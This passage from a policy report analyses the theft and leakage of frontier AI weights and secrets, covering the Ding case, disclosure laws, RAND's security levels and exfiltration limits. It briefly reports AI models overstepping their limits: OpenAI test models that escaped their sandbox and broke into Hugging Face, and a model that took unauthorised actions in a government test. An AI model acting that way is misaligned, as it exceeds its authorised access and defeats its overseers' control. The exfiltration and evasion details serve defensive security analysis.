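Ding's company, Zhisuan, had far less to show. MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm, gave it seed funding (a start-up's first, usually small, investment) in exchange for a stake, according to the State Department statement summarised in IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). Ding had mentioned his experience with Google's internal systems when he applied, so his background helped him get the money, but it is less clear that the stolen files did. Public accounts of the case describe pitches and plans but no working product, and his lawyer told the jury that he had never used the documents.

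To copy Google's AI chip, he would have needed engineers to turn the descriptions into a design ready for manufacture, a factory able to make advanced chips, and more engineers to find out why the first samples failed. American export controls also make it hard for a Chinese start-up to use the best factories. The software documents were more practical to use. A company that already has thousands of chips could learn from how Google divides work among its chips, even if it bought its own from someone else. Zhisuan planned to sell a product that did something similar.

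The same pages would therefore have been worth much more to a large Chinese chip maker than to Ding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an established company needs three years to design a chip and two more to start producing it. Documents that halved the design time would save it a year and a half out of five. A founder with no chip team or factory would save nothing until he had both. Ding built nothing, which shows how little the files helped one man with a small company, but the result could have been different if he had sold them.

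### What competitors could learn from Claude Code

Competitors could use material from the Claude Code leak at once, because they already had models, programmers and similar products. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) reports that the code showed how the assistant coordinates several AI agents and decides which actions need permission. The article also describes unreleased features, including Kairos, which runs in the background and tidies up the assistant's memory overnight, and Buddy, a virtual pet.

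Collections of Claude Code's system prompts also appeared online. A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The prompts mainly show how Anthropic directs the model after training, although IBTimes UK suggests that they show how it is trained. They are still useful to competitors. If a company has found by trial and error which wording stops its assistant from deleting files, a competitor can learn it just by reading the prompt.

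Independent developers, including Sigrid Jin, rewrote parts of Claude Code, but no rival company is publicly known to have used the leaked material. A company that did would be unlikely to admit it, since it could face a lawsuit, and a copied idea such as overnight memory tidying leaves no trace in the new product. The advantage to competitors was probably modest, because they can study much of how Claude Code behaves by using it. The leak mostly gave them earlier notice of unreleased features, which they would have seen as soon as Anthropic launched them.

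### What it takes to run a stolen model

A stolen closed model would differ from all of these because it is a finished product, but only for someone who has the computers to run it. As with LLaMA, the size of the file sets the minimum memory:

- **A small model:** 7 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes (4 bits) = 3.5 gigabytes. This fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.
- **A large model:** 1 trillion parameters × 1 byte (8 bits) = 1,000 gigabytes, or 1 terabyte. Dividing by 80 gigabytes per processor gives 12.5, so it takes at least 13 processors just to hold the file.

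Running the large model takes more than that, because the processors also need memory for the conversation in progress. Data-centre machines commonly hold eight processors each, so a practical minimum would be two machines, or 16 processors. Newer processors have more memory, so fewer are needed, but leading models have also grown. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). At 8 bits per parameter, it would need at least 35 of the 80-gigabyte processors.

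A serious criminal gang could afford to run a stolen model. At the $4 per processor-hour implied by Stanford's figures, renting 16 processors costs $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month. But the gang would have to trust a cloud company with a stolen file, or buy the processors and find somewhere to house and cool them. It would also need engineers who can split a model across many processors, possibly without the software the model's maker wrote for the purpose. Most criminals lack these skills and can more easily use free open-weight models.

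A state or a large technology company already has the machines and engineers to run the largest models. It can also run many copies at once, which matters for tasks such as searching thousands of programs for flaws. The size of these models therefore protects them much better from small-time thieves than from the attackers who most worry RAND and Leopold Aschenbrenner.

That protection is also temporary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best models within a year or less. The estimate appears in *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings. Someone who could not run a stolen model today could probably download an equally capable one for free within a year.

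### How quickly the advantage fades

The delay before open-weight models catch up is a rough guide to how long a stolen model keeps its value. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

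Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI uses its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks a model can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only computer security skills. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

| What was compared | How far open models trailed | Source |
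|---|---|---|
| Combined index, December 2026 | About 3 months | Raschka |
| Combined index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task, September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Computer security, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

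The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that the shorter estimates may be too short. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or by accident, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is.

A lag of a few months can also mean a fair difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4 ÷ 5.5). Open models are improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months, and would catch up in about 11 months if both trends held. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, doubts that they will, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

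These figures support the view that secrets lose their value quickly. A thief who took a month to get a stolen model working would use up about a third of a 93-day lead. The thief would also have to keep stealing newer versions, because the stolen file does not improve by itself.

The opposing argument is that a lead of a few months can matter. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview so that selected companies could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a model as good. Defenders have until open models catch up to do this, and a theft would take that time away from them. Open models also trail by more in computer security than most of these measures suggest.

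Open models can already do real damage in cybersecurity. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A closed model stolen on the same day would probably have been half a year ahead of GLM 5.3.

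How much a thief gains also depends on whether the maker already sells the model. If it does, anyone can pay to use the model, so the thief mainly gains privacy and freedom from the maker's safeguards. A rival laboratory could also collect as many of the model's answers as it liked to train a model of its own.

Stealing an unreleased model would bring all of this, plus an ability that nobody outside the company could buy. The lead would also last longer. Raschka points out that laboratories may reach a given score in private well before they release a model that does so. If a thief took a model three months before its release, and open models needed another three months after release to match it, the lead would last six months instead of three. None of the known leaks involved a model like that. LLaMA came close to models that people could already use, and Miqu was four months old when it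 leaked, so the small harm they did is a poor guide to the harm that stealing an unreleased model would do.

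## What goes undetected or undisclosed

The theft of an unreleased model would probably do more harm than any known leak, and outsiders would be less likely to hear about it. No such theft had become public by early December 2026. Perhaps nobody has succeeded, but a company may also have failed to detect a theft, or detected one and not disclosed it.

### Why leaks are easier to see than thefts

Posting leaked weights online reveals the leak. People download the file, test it and argue about where it came from, so the list of known online leaks of popular models is probably close to complete. But someone who steals weights for private use, or for a government, has good reason to stay silent. Because of this selection effect, the known cases tend to involve people who wanted an audience or made mistakes.

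Copying also leaves the original in place, so the company's service works as before. An engineer will eventually notice that a prototype chip is missing, but the only sign of a copied weights file may be a log entry, which somebody has to keep and read. Google had logs of Linwei Ding's uploads for up to 19 months before anyone looked at them. If it had deleted such logs after a year, it would have lost the ones from the first seven months of copying.

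A private theft could still be discovered if a spy confessed or defected, or if a company recognised its own model in a rival's product. But a spy agency that ran the model only on its own computers would avoid that last risk.

How reassuring the silence is depends on how many thefts one has in mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies notice half of all thefts and that the public learns of half of those. Each theft then has a 25% chance of becoming public, and the chance that none does is:

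- 75% after one theft
- 42% after three (0.75³)
- 6% after ten (0.75¹⁰)

On these figures, the lack of publicly known thefts is decent evidence against frequent theft but weak evidence against one or two. Harris and Harris's anonymous sources, who said states regularly steal weights, could still be right if states are much harder to catch. Nobody knows what share of thefts become public, but if it were one in 20, ten thefts would leave no public trace about 60% of the time.

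### How long discovery and disclosure took

A loss can stay hidden first from the company and then from the public. The known cases give some idea of both delays.

| Case | First act to discovery by the company | Discovery to public knowledge | How the company found out | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Unknown, but at most about 4 months | About 15 months from the staff meeting | Not public | Two insiders told The New York Times |
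| Google (Ding) | 19 months | About 10 weeks | News of his pitch in Beijing, then a search of its logs | Indictment |
| xAI (Li), alleged | 17 days | Less than 3 weeks | Routine review of logs | Lawsuit |
| Anthropic (Mythos) | Unknown, but probably at most 14 days | Unknown, but at most 14 days | Possibly from journalists | Bloomberg report |
| OpenAI (recorder), alleged | About 2 days | 13 days | Search of the room | Justice Department |

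The figures for Ding come from the dates in the Justice Department's first indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024). Google's monitoring caught his last upload within six days, but the company was very slow to detect his earlier ones.

For the Mythos case, the 14 days run from 7 April 2026, the start date given in VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, to Bloomberg's story on 21 April. The group gave reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. A foreign intelligence service would be very unlikely to reveal its access this way. Anthropic may not have known about the group before Bloomberg asked. It said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the supplier's environment.

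A company can find a breach quickly and still not know what it lost. OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder about two days after someone secretly installed it, but its contents were encrypted, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

Another case from 2026 suggests that companies cannot always be relied on to notice what leaves their own networks. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test, although OpenAI may have seen something odd earlier. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models had moved through several computers on OpenAI's research network before they found one that was connected to the internet.

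The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because the table leaves out every theft that is still secret. Recent thefts are especially likely to be missing. Ding's copying took more than 21 months to become public. A theft that began after February 2025 and took as long to become public would still be unknown in December 2026. That period covers every leading model now on sale.

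### What security agencies have said

Intelligence agencies may know about thefts that companies have missed. American agencies have commented on threats to AI laboratories several times in 2026, most fully in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September advisory from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of drawing billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

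The advisory concerns distillation, which does not require a model's weights. A company that already had the weights could generate all the answers it wanted on its own machines, so it would have less reason to buy accounts in bulk and hide behind go-betweens. This is modest evidence that the six companies do not have the weights of the models they were copying. It is much weaker evidence that Chinese intelligence services lack them, because those services might keep a stolen model away from firms whose products foreigners can examine.

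In the Justice Department's announcement of Abdulrahman Alfozan's October arrest, FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting American superintelligence technology "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton promised to guard American intellectual property against foreign threats, but neither official announced that a foreign state had stolen a model.

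Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If they are right, the agencies may also have missed thefts. An agency that knew of a theft might not disclose it, to protect its source.

### What companies must report

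Three recent sets of rules require or encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has a code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show they comply.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When theft of weights counts | If it results in death or bodily injury | If it results in death or bodily injury | When an unauthorised person accesses or transfers them |
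| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing it or having good reason to believe it | 5 days from becoming aware |
| Who receives the report | State Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Nothing automatic |
| OpenAI's 2023 intrusion | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
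| Silent theft of weights | Not covered unless it leads to serious harm | Not covered unless it leads to serious harm | Probably covered |

The condition about death or injury makes the American laws nearly useless for revealing thefts. Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), taking a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. A developer could know that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model and have no duty under this law to tell the state. If the thief used the model to injure someone a year later, the developer would have 15 days to report it after discovering that the theft had led to the injury.

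The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This could apply to a stolen model that helped someone make a biological weapon, but again only after the harm had happened. A separate 24-hour reporting rule covers incidents that pose an imminent risk of death. Read literally, it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a theft by people who are still planning an attack.

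An earlier version of New York's Act, published by the New York State Senate, was broader. It counted theft, accidental release or unauthorised access to weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. After the governor negotiated changes, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced this with California's condition. New York's reporting deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but neither deadline applies to a theft that falls outside both laws. The maximum fine for a first failure to report is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for the companies it applies to, since they all have revenue above $500 million.

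SB 53 did not require anyone to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which led to no known deaths or injuries. The law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that he still considers it strong, that he had worked to produce a bill the governor would sign, and that the work was not finished. The governor had vetoed his previous attempt.

The European code is the only one of the three written to address thefts that may go unnoticed. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. The definition covers access to the weights as well as copying. Companies must send a first report within five days, even if they have only a reasonable suspicion that a breach occurred, and update it at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident.

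However, the code is voluntary and its wording is open to dispute. Under the code, companies report a breach if the "involvement" of their model led to it, which does not clearly describe a human stealing the model. The AI Act's definitions also take precedence over the code, and the Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights, without mentioning weights. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the code leaves the reporting criteria unclear and gives companies some leeway.

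None of these rules would clearly have covered the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, because the intruder took details from staff discussions and reportedly did not reach the systems that held the models. The European definition includes a model's "associated assets", but only those in the same secure storage as the weights. All three sets of rules therefore largely fail to cover stolen methods, although many security researchers consider methods as valuable as weights.

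A company also can't report a theft it hasn't found. One that keeps few logs will have less to report, so a strict reporting duty could discourage it from looking. Both state laws partly address this by requiring large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and forbidding materially misleading statements about whether they follow those plans. That gives regulators something to check before a theft happens.

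### Whether companies should disclose

The argument for secrecy is strongest in the first days after a discovery. An announcement can reveal an unfixed weakness to other attackers, and it alerts the intruder, who may then destroy evidence or leave the country. OpenAI said nothing publicly when it found the recorder. Prosecutors say that the camera it then installed filmed Alfozan returning to the room on 5 October. They would probably not have that footage if OpenAI had announced the discovery on 1 October.

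Collecting incident reports also creates a new target, because the files may describe each laboratory's weaknesses. California therefore tells officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing reports on. New York lets its officials send reports to other agencies, including the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. California's legislators can receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025).

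Openness can also put a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have disclosed models escaping their test environments, and both got bad publicity for it. KQED points out that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI does not mean that nothing similar happened to them. Requiring all developers to disclose such incidents would remove much of this disadvantage.

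These reasons for secrecy weaken with time. The public learned of the recorder after 13 days and of Ding's thefts after about ten weeks, by which time the FBI had searched his home and accounts. Neither reason explains why OpenAI kept quiet about the forum intrusion for 15 months. It said it had fixed the problem, and it had no police investigation to protect.

The executives' reason, that the intruder had taken no customer or partner information, resembles the reasoning behind ordinary data-breach law, which protects people whose personal details a company has lost. The breach at Mercor, which put contractors' identity documents at risk, led to a lawsuit within five days. But people whose own details are safe can also have reason to know about a theft. According to Jackson, some OpenAI employees worried that foreign states could exploit the same kind of weakness. Other laboratories could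 have checked their own forums if they had known about the breach. If a thief took a model that was good at finding software flaws, companies everywhere would need to be told so that they could fix their software faster.

A confidential report within days, followed by publication once the danger has passed, would meet most of the objections on both sides. The European code provides for the report but not the publication. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences California's incident reports will have. The yearly summaries may not add much, because so few companies build frontier models. The experts who led the drafting of the European rules assumed the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. If a summary mentioned a single theft of weights, readers could guess the victim from a short list, so officials might leave the theft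 out. Naming the company after a fixed period, such as six months, would avoid the guessing, but neither state's law provides for it.

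## How well the leading companies could resist theft of their weights

Which attackers a company could keep away from its weights is a better test of its security than its list of known losses, because outsiders may never hear of a successful theft. RAND designed a scale for measuring this in its 2024 report on protecting weights, and much of the later debate uses it.

### How RAND built its scale

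Sella Nevo and colleagues sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single attack. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes a system that could probably stop most attacks from the matching category. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget for one attack | Examples | Matching level |
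|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or one insider | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
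| OC4 | 100 specialists, for a year, with a state's infrastructure | Up to $10 million | Ordinary operations by intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, for years, with a state's infrastructure | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

The most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A laboratory therefore needs SL5 only if one of these states ranks the laboratory's weights among its few most important targets.

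The team then listed 38 ways to get at weights, from deceiving staff and compromising suppliers to armed break-ins. It generally kept a method only if it found a real example, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely. The experts scored each method's feasibility for each category of attacker and debated the scores in workshops. RAND then looked at which attackers could use the method each protective measure guards against, and assigned the measure to the lowest of their levels. States could feasibly use eight methods that attackers in OC1 to OC3 could not, so a company that plans only for criminals may not have considered them.

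The scores are rounded judgements, and the experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. They also date from 2024, before AI agents could do much of a hacker's work. The start-up Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Work that once took ten professionals several months may now need fewer people and less money, which would move some attackers up the scale. Defenders can use the same tools, but RAND's budgets probably overstate what each kind of attack costs today.

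### What each level requires

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

- **SL1** is ordinary good practice, such as a second proof of identity at login, prompt software updates and a log of who opens sensitive files.
- **SL2** applies the basics everywhere, without gaps. The weights stay on servers and off laptops, and outsiders test the defences. It does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.
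- **SL3** keeps the weights in a few closely watched places. Staff can use them only through software that makes copying difficult. The company also monitors for insider threats and regularly searches its premises for hidden devices.
- **SL4** relies on hardware for the most important protections, because a capable state may know of flaws in any software. The company vets its investors, and its security team can refuse to compromise when other departments object.
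- **SL5** cuts the weights off from outside networks entirely, except for the copies that serve customers. The company tries to keep even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a strong attacker gets through any one layer half the time, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers (0.5²), about 6% with four and about 0.4% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off all eight, an attacker only needs to steal that account.

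In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that developing the missing measures might take about five years. It also thought companies could not feasibly protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. This is a serious limitation for companies that sell online access to their models.

The experts disagreed widely about these upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A company that meets every SL4 requirement would be harder to rob than one at SL3, but nobody can be confident that it would stop the attackers in the OC4 row.

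RAND's most urgent advice was more modest. RAND listed eight priorities:

- Write a security plan aimed specifically at the theft of weights.
- Keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems.
- Reduce the number of people who can reach them.
- Make it harder to copy weights through the software that uses them.
- Set up a programme to detect insider threats.
- Use several layers of defence in case one fails.
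- Hire skilled outsiders to attack the company as a real enemy would.
- Use hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs.

RAND thought a company could implement most of these security measures within about a year if it made them a priority. In 2024 the frontier laboratories had not yet fully implemented them.

### Where the known cases fall

The categories below are rough estimates based on the definitions in RAND's scale. RAND itself did not classify the cases in this report. The categories describe the attacker, not the value of what the attacker obtained.

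| Case | Who obtained the material | Rough category |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 2026 | Anyone, because Anthropic published it by mistake | None |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Someone with a download link from Meta | None |
| Miqu, 2024 | An employee of a customer | OC3, as an insider |
| Ding; Li (alleged); Alfozan (alleged) | Employees | OC3, as insiders |
| NovelAI, 2022 | An unidentified intruder | Probably OC1 to OC3 |
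| OpenAI forum, 2023 | A private individual, in the executives' view | Probably OC1 to OC3 |
| Mercor, 2026 | Criminals | OC3 |
| Mythos, 2026 | Members of an online forum, including a contractor | OC3, because of the contractor |
| Cathedral, 2026 | A small start-up with AI agents | OC2 or OC3 |

Nothing public suggests that any of these losses required a state's resources. Several required no special skill because insiders took material they could already access, and RAND puts insiders in OC3 because of that access. A company that had fully reached SL3 could probably have prevented most of the cases in which someone took material from its own systems. SL3 would not have prevented LLaMA's spread, because Meta chose to share the weights.

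Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the table is not evidence that states are uninterested in stealing weights.

### Fewer people and a second approval

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. As an invented example, suppose each person with access has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of leaking the weights or losing control of their account to a thief. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then about 63% with 1,000 people (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and about 3% with 30.

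Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Better software can narrow this disagreement by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy its weights. If 1,000 researchers can query and test a model but only 30 can copy the weights, the risk of theft depends more on those 30.

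A company can also require a second person to approve any sensitive action. A disloyal employee, or a thief who has stolen an employee's password, then needs another employee's approval. Romeo Dean guessed that about five of 1,000 employees with access to a company's weights might be leaking to a foreign state. If one of the five asked a randomly chosen colleague for approval, the chance of reaching another of the five would be 4 in 999, or 0.4%.

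The bigger danger is an honest colleague who approves a request without thinking. At Google, a colleague agreed to scan Linwei Ding's badge while he was in China. People do favours for colleagues, so whoever approves a request needs to understand it and feel free to refuse.

### Keeping weights encrypted while the model runs

Encryption easily protects weights in storage or on their way between computers. But a processor has to decrypt them before using them, because it cannot do ordinary calculations on encrypted numbers. Someone who controls the machine while the weights are decrypted may be able to copy them from its memory.

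Confidential computing tries to close this gap:

1. The company stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate system.
2. The processor sends that system a signed report of the software it is running.
3. If the software is on the approved list, the system releases the key.
4. The processor unlocks the weights inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read.

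Even an administrator of the machine then sees only scrambled data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. Companies using it must still trust the chip's maker, and a flaw in the approved software could let an attacker read the weights from inside the protected area.

### Limiting outgoing data

A company can also restrict how quickly data leaves the systems that hold its weights. For a one-terabyte model, the time needed to copy the file out is:

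- 1 terabyte × 8 bits per byte = 8 trillion bits
- At 1 gigabit a second: 8 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours
- At 1 megabit a second: 8 trillion ÷ 1 million = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

A thief could finish overnight at the faster speed, before anyone read the logs, but would have to avoid notice for three months at the slower one. RAND's SL4 requires the speed limit to be enforced in hardware, because an intruder who controls the software could otherwise raise it.

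The delay helps only if the company detects the theft before it finishes. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads, and a company that slow would still lose its weights. A thief could also shorten the delay by quantising the model before moving it. If the stored model uses 8 bits per weight, reducing that to 4 would cut the 93 days to about 46.

A long delay reduces what the thief gains, even if nobody detects the theft. By one measure, open-weight models trailed the best public closed models by the same 93 days in early December 2026, so a stolen copy of a released model might be worth little by the time it was complete.

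A limit of one megabit a second is also too low for a popular service. Suppose 10,000 customers are each receiving 50 tokens a second, and each token takes up 4 bytes:

10,000 × 50 × 4 × 8 = 16 million bits, or 16 megabits, a second

At that rate, copying out a terabyte would take just under six days. A thief who used the whole connection would cut off every customer, which the company would certainly notice. Using a tenth of it would take about 58 days, but the transfer might pass for ordinary traffic. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and hardly affected legitimate work, while others thought the limits were ineffective and would severely harm it.

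Limiting bandwidth would inconvenience researchers most. Downloading 10 gigabytes of test results would take 80 seconds at 1 gigabit a second, but about 22 hours at 1 megabit a second. Moving the whole model to another data centre at the slower speed would take three months unless the company made an exception, and each exception would give thieves an opportunity.

### What a data limit cannot protect

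The limit works because weights are large. Most of a company's other secrets are not.

| Material | Approximate size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Claude Code's source map | 60 megabytes | Half a second | 8 minutes |
| Two thousand pages of plain text | 6 megabytes | A twentieth of a second | 48 seconds |
| A short description of a new method | 1 kilobyte | Almost no time | Less than a hundredth of a second |

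Because methods are so easy to carry away, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues created a second set of five levels for protecting them, drawing on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts in 2025. A company would first secure its weights to a suitable level and then add measures for its methods. If it thought thieves were more likely to go after the weights, it could reasonably choose SL4 for the weights and only the second level for the methods.

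The main extra measure is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that no employee learns everything. At the top level, employees cannot work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the company may have to house researchers on site. Separating knowledge this way would be a heavy burden in AI research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different projects. Cybersecurity experts doubted that the costlier physical measures, such as shielded rooms, were worth the money, while most experts from intelligence agencies considered them essential for defending against states.

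### What the companies promise

The leading companies publish, and often revise, frameworks that describe the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. The 2025 versions differed widely in how strong an attacker each company planned for.

Anthropic was the most specific about its security. In May 2025 it adopted ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4. It said these included more than 100 security controls, such as two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3. Anthropic aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not states that target it specifically. About a week before the release, it also narrowed the standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that handle the weights. These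 employees are the best placed to steal the weights, and SL3 is supposed to protect against them.

Google DeepMind tied its framework to RAND's scale, recommending SL2 for several kinds of dangerous capability and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. But it presented these as levels the whole industry should adopt and argued that one company's precautions do much less good if others do not match them.

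OpenAI's April 2025 framework required stronger security before the company deployed a model with "high" capability in a dangerous area, but did not specify a RAND security level. It also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Meta promised to restrict a model with critical risks to a small number of experts and protect it from theft, as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable. This wording lets Meta decide how much security it can afford.

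In August 2025, xAI said its security was good enough to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. That same month, it discovered engineer Xuechen Li's alleged copying. An employee is a non-state actor, so the allegation gives some reason to doubt xAI's claim, although xAI has not specified that Li took any weights.

No company claimed in these promises that it could already keep out a determined state. The promises are also statements of intent, so an outsider cannot tell from them how well a company has carried out its plans.

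### Independent assessments

There is little independent evidence. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories had roughly finished SL2 and were moving towards a solid SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4. Thiergart stressed that this was a personal estimate and that nobody states these levels publicly.

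If Thiergart is right, most laboratories could fend off ordinary hackers but were still building their defences against insiders and organised criminals. This is consistent with the public cases, many of which involve insiders. It also fits Dean's view that Google might already be able to stop criminals and insiders, but not states. Both assessments are informed guesses rather than the results of audits.

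Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. These evaluators could check whether the company's controls work as it describes, which someone reading its policies cannot do. They would be most useful for this if they included counterespionage specialists and published their findings. They also increase the number of people with access, so Anthropic has to monitor them as it would its own staff.

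### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights", as quoted by Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It was also meant to improve alignment, or how reliably the model follows its users' intentions and human values.

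*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. However, Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks earlier that year after two incidents, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks in August.

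Delaying training protects weights better than delaying release. Once a model is trained, a thief can steal its weights whether or not customers can use it. By waiting, Anthropic gets extra time before training starts, and then further time while the model trains. Johnson describes the announcement as a delayed release, but Amodei discussed pauses in releases separately.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has also tightened its internal security and moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow. The company could extend the delay to the model's release if it is not satisfied by January. It has not said publicly how many of these staff will work on protecting weights, or which attackers it expects to be able to stop after these changes.

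The six-week delay is short by the estimates of RAND, which allowed a year for its most urgent measures and suggested five years for the hardest ones. In six weeks, a company can remove unnecessary accounts or tighten its data limits, but it cannot redesign a data centre. The delay is therefore more likely to help Anthropic finish work already under way than to make it safe from theft by states.

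Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, but critics who want slower AI development were less impressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction. But the AI Futures Project's modelling suggested that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. The estimate covers only AI progress, not whether the weights will be harder to steal.

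### Does competition discourage security?

Security work takes time from the people who build models. A company that spends six months rebuilding its systems may lose customers to one that does not, and customers can't easily tell which company is more secure. Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly argued that no laboratory would accept a 10% slowdown alone. The 2025 frameworks offer some support for this argument, since OpenAI's allowed for weaker requirements if a competitor took fewer precautions, and Google DeepMind's linked the value of its precautions to what other companies did.

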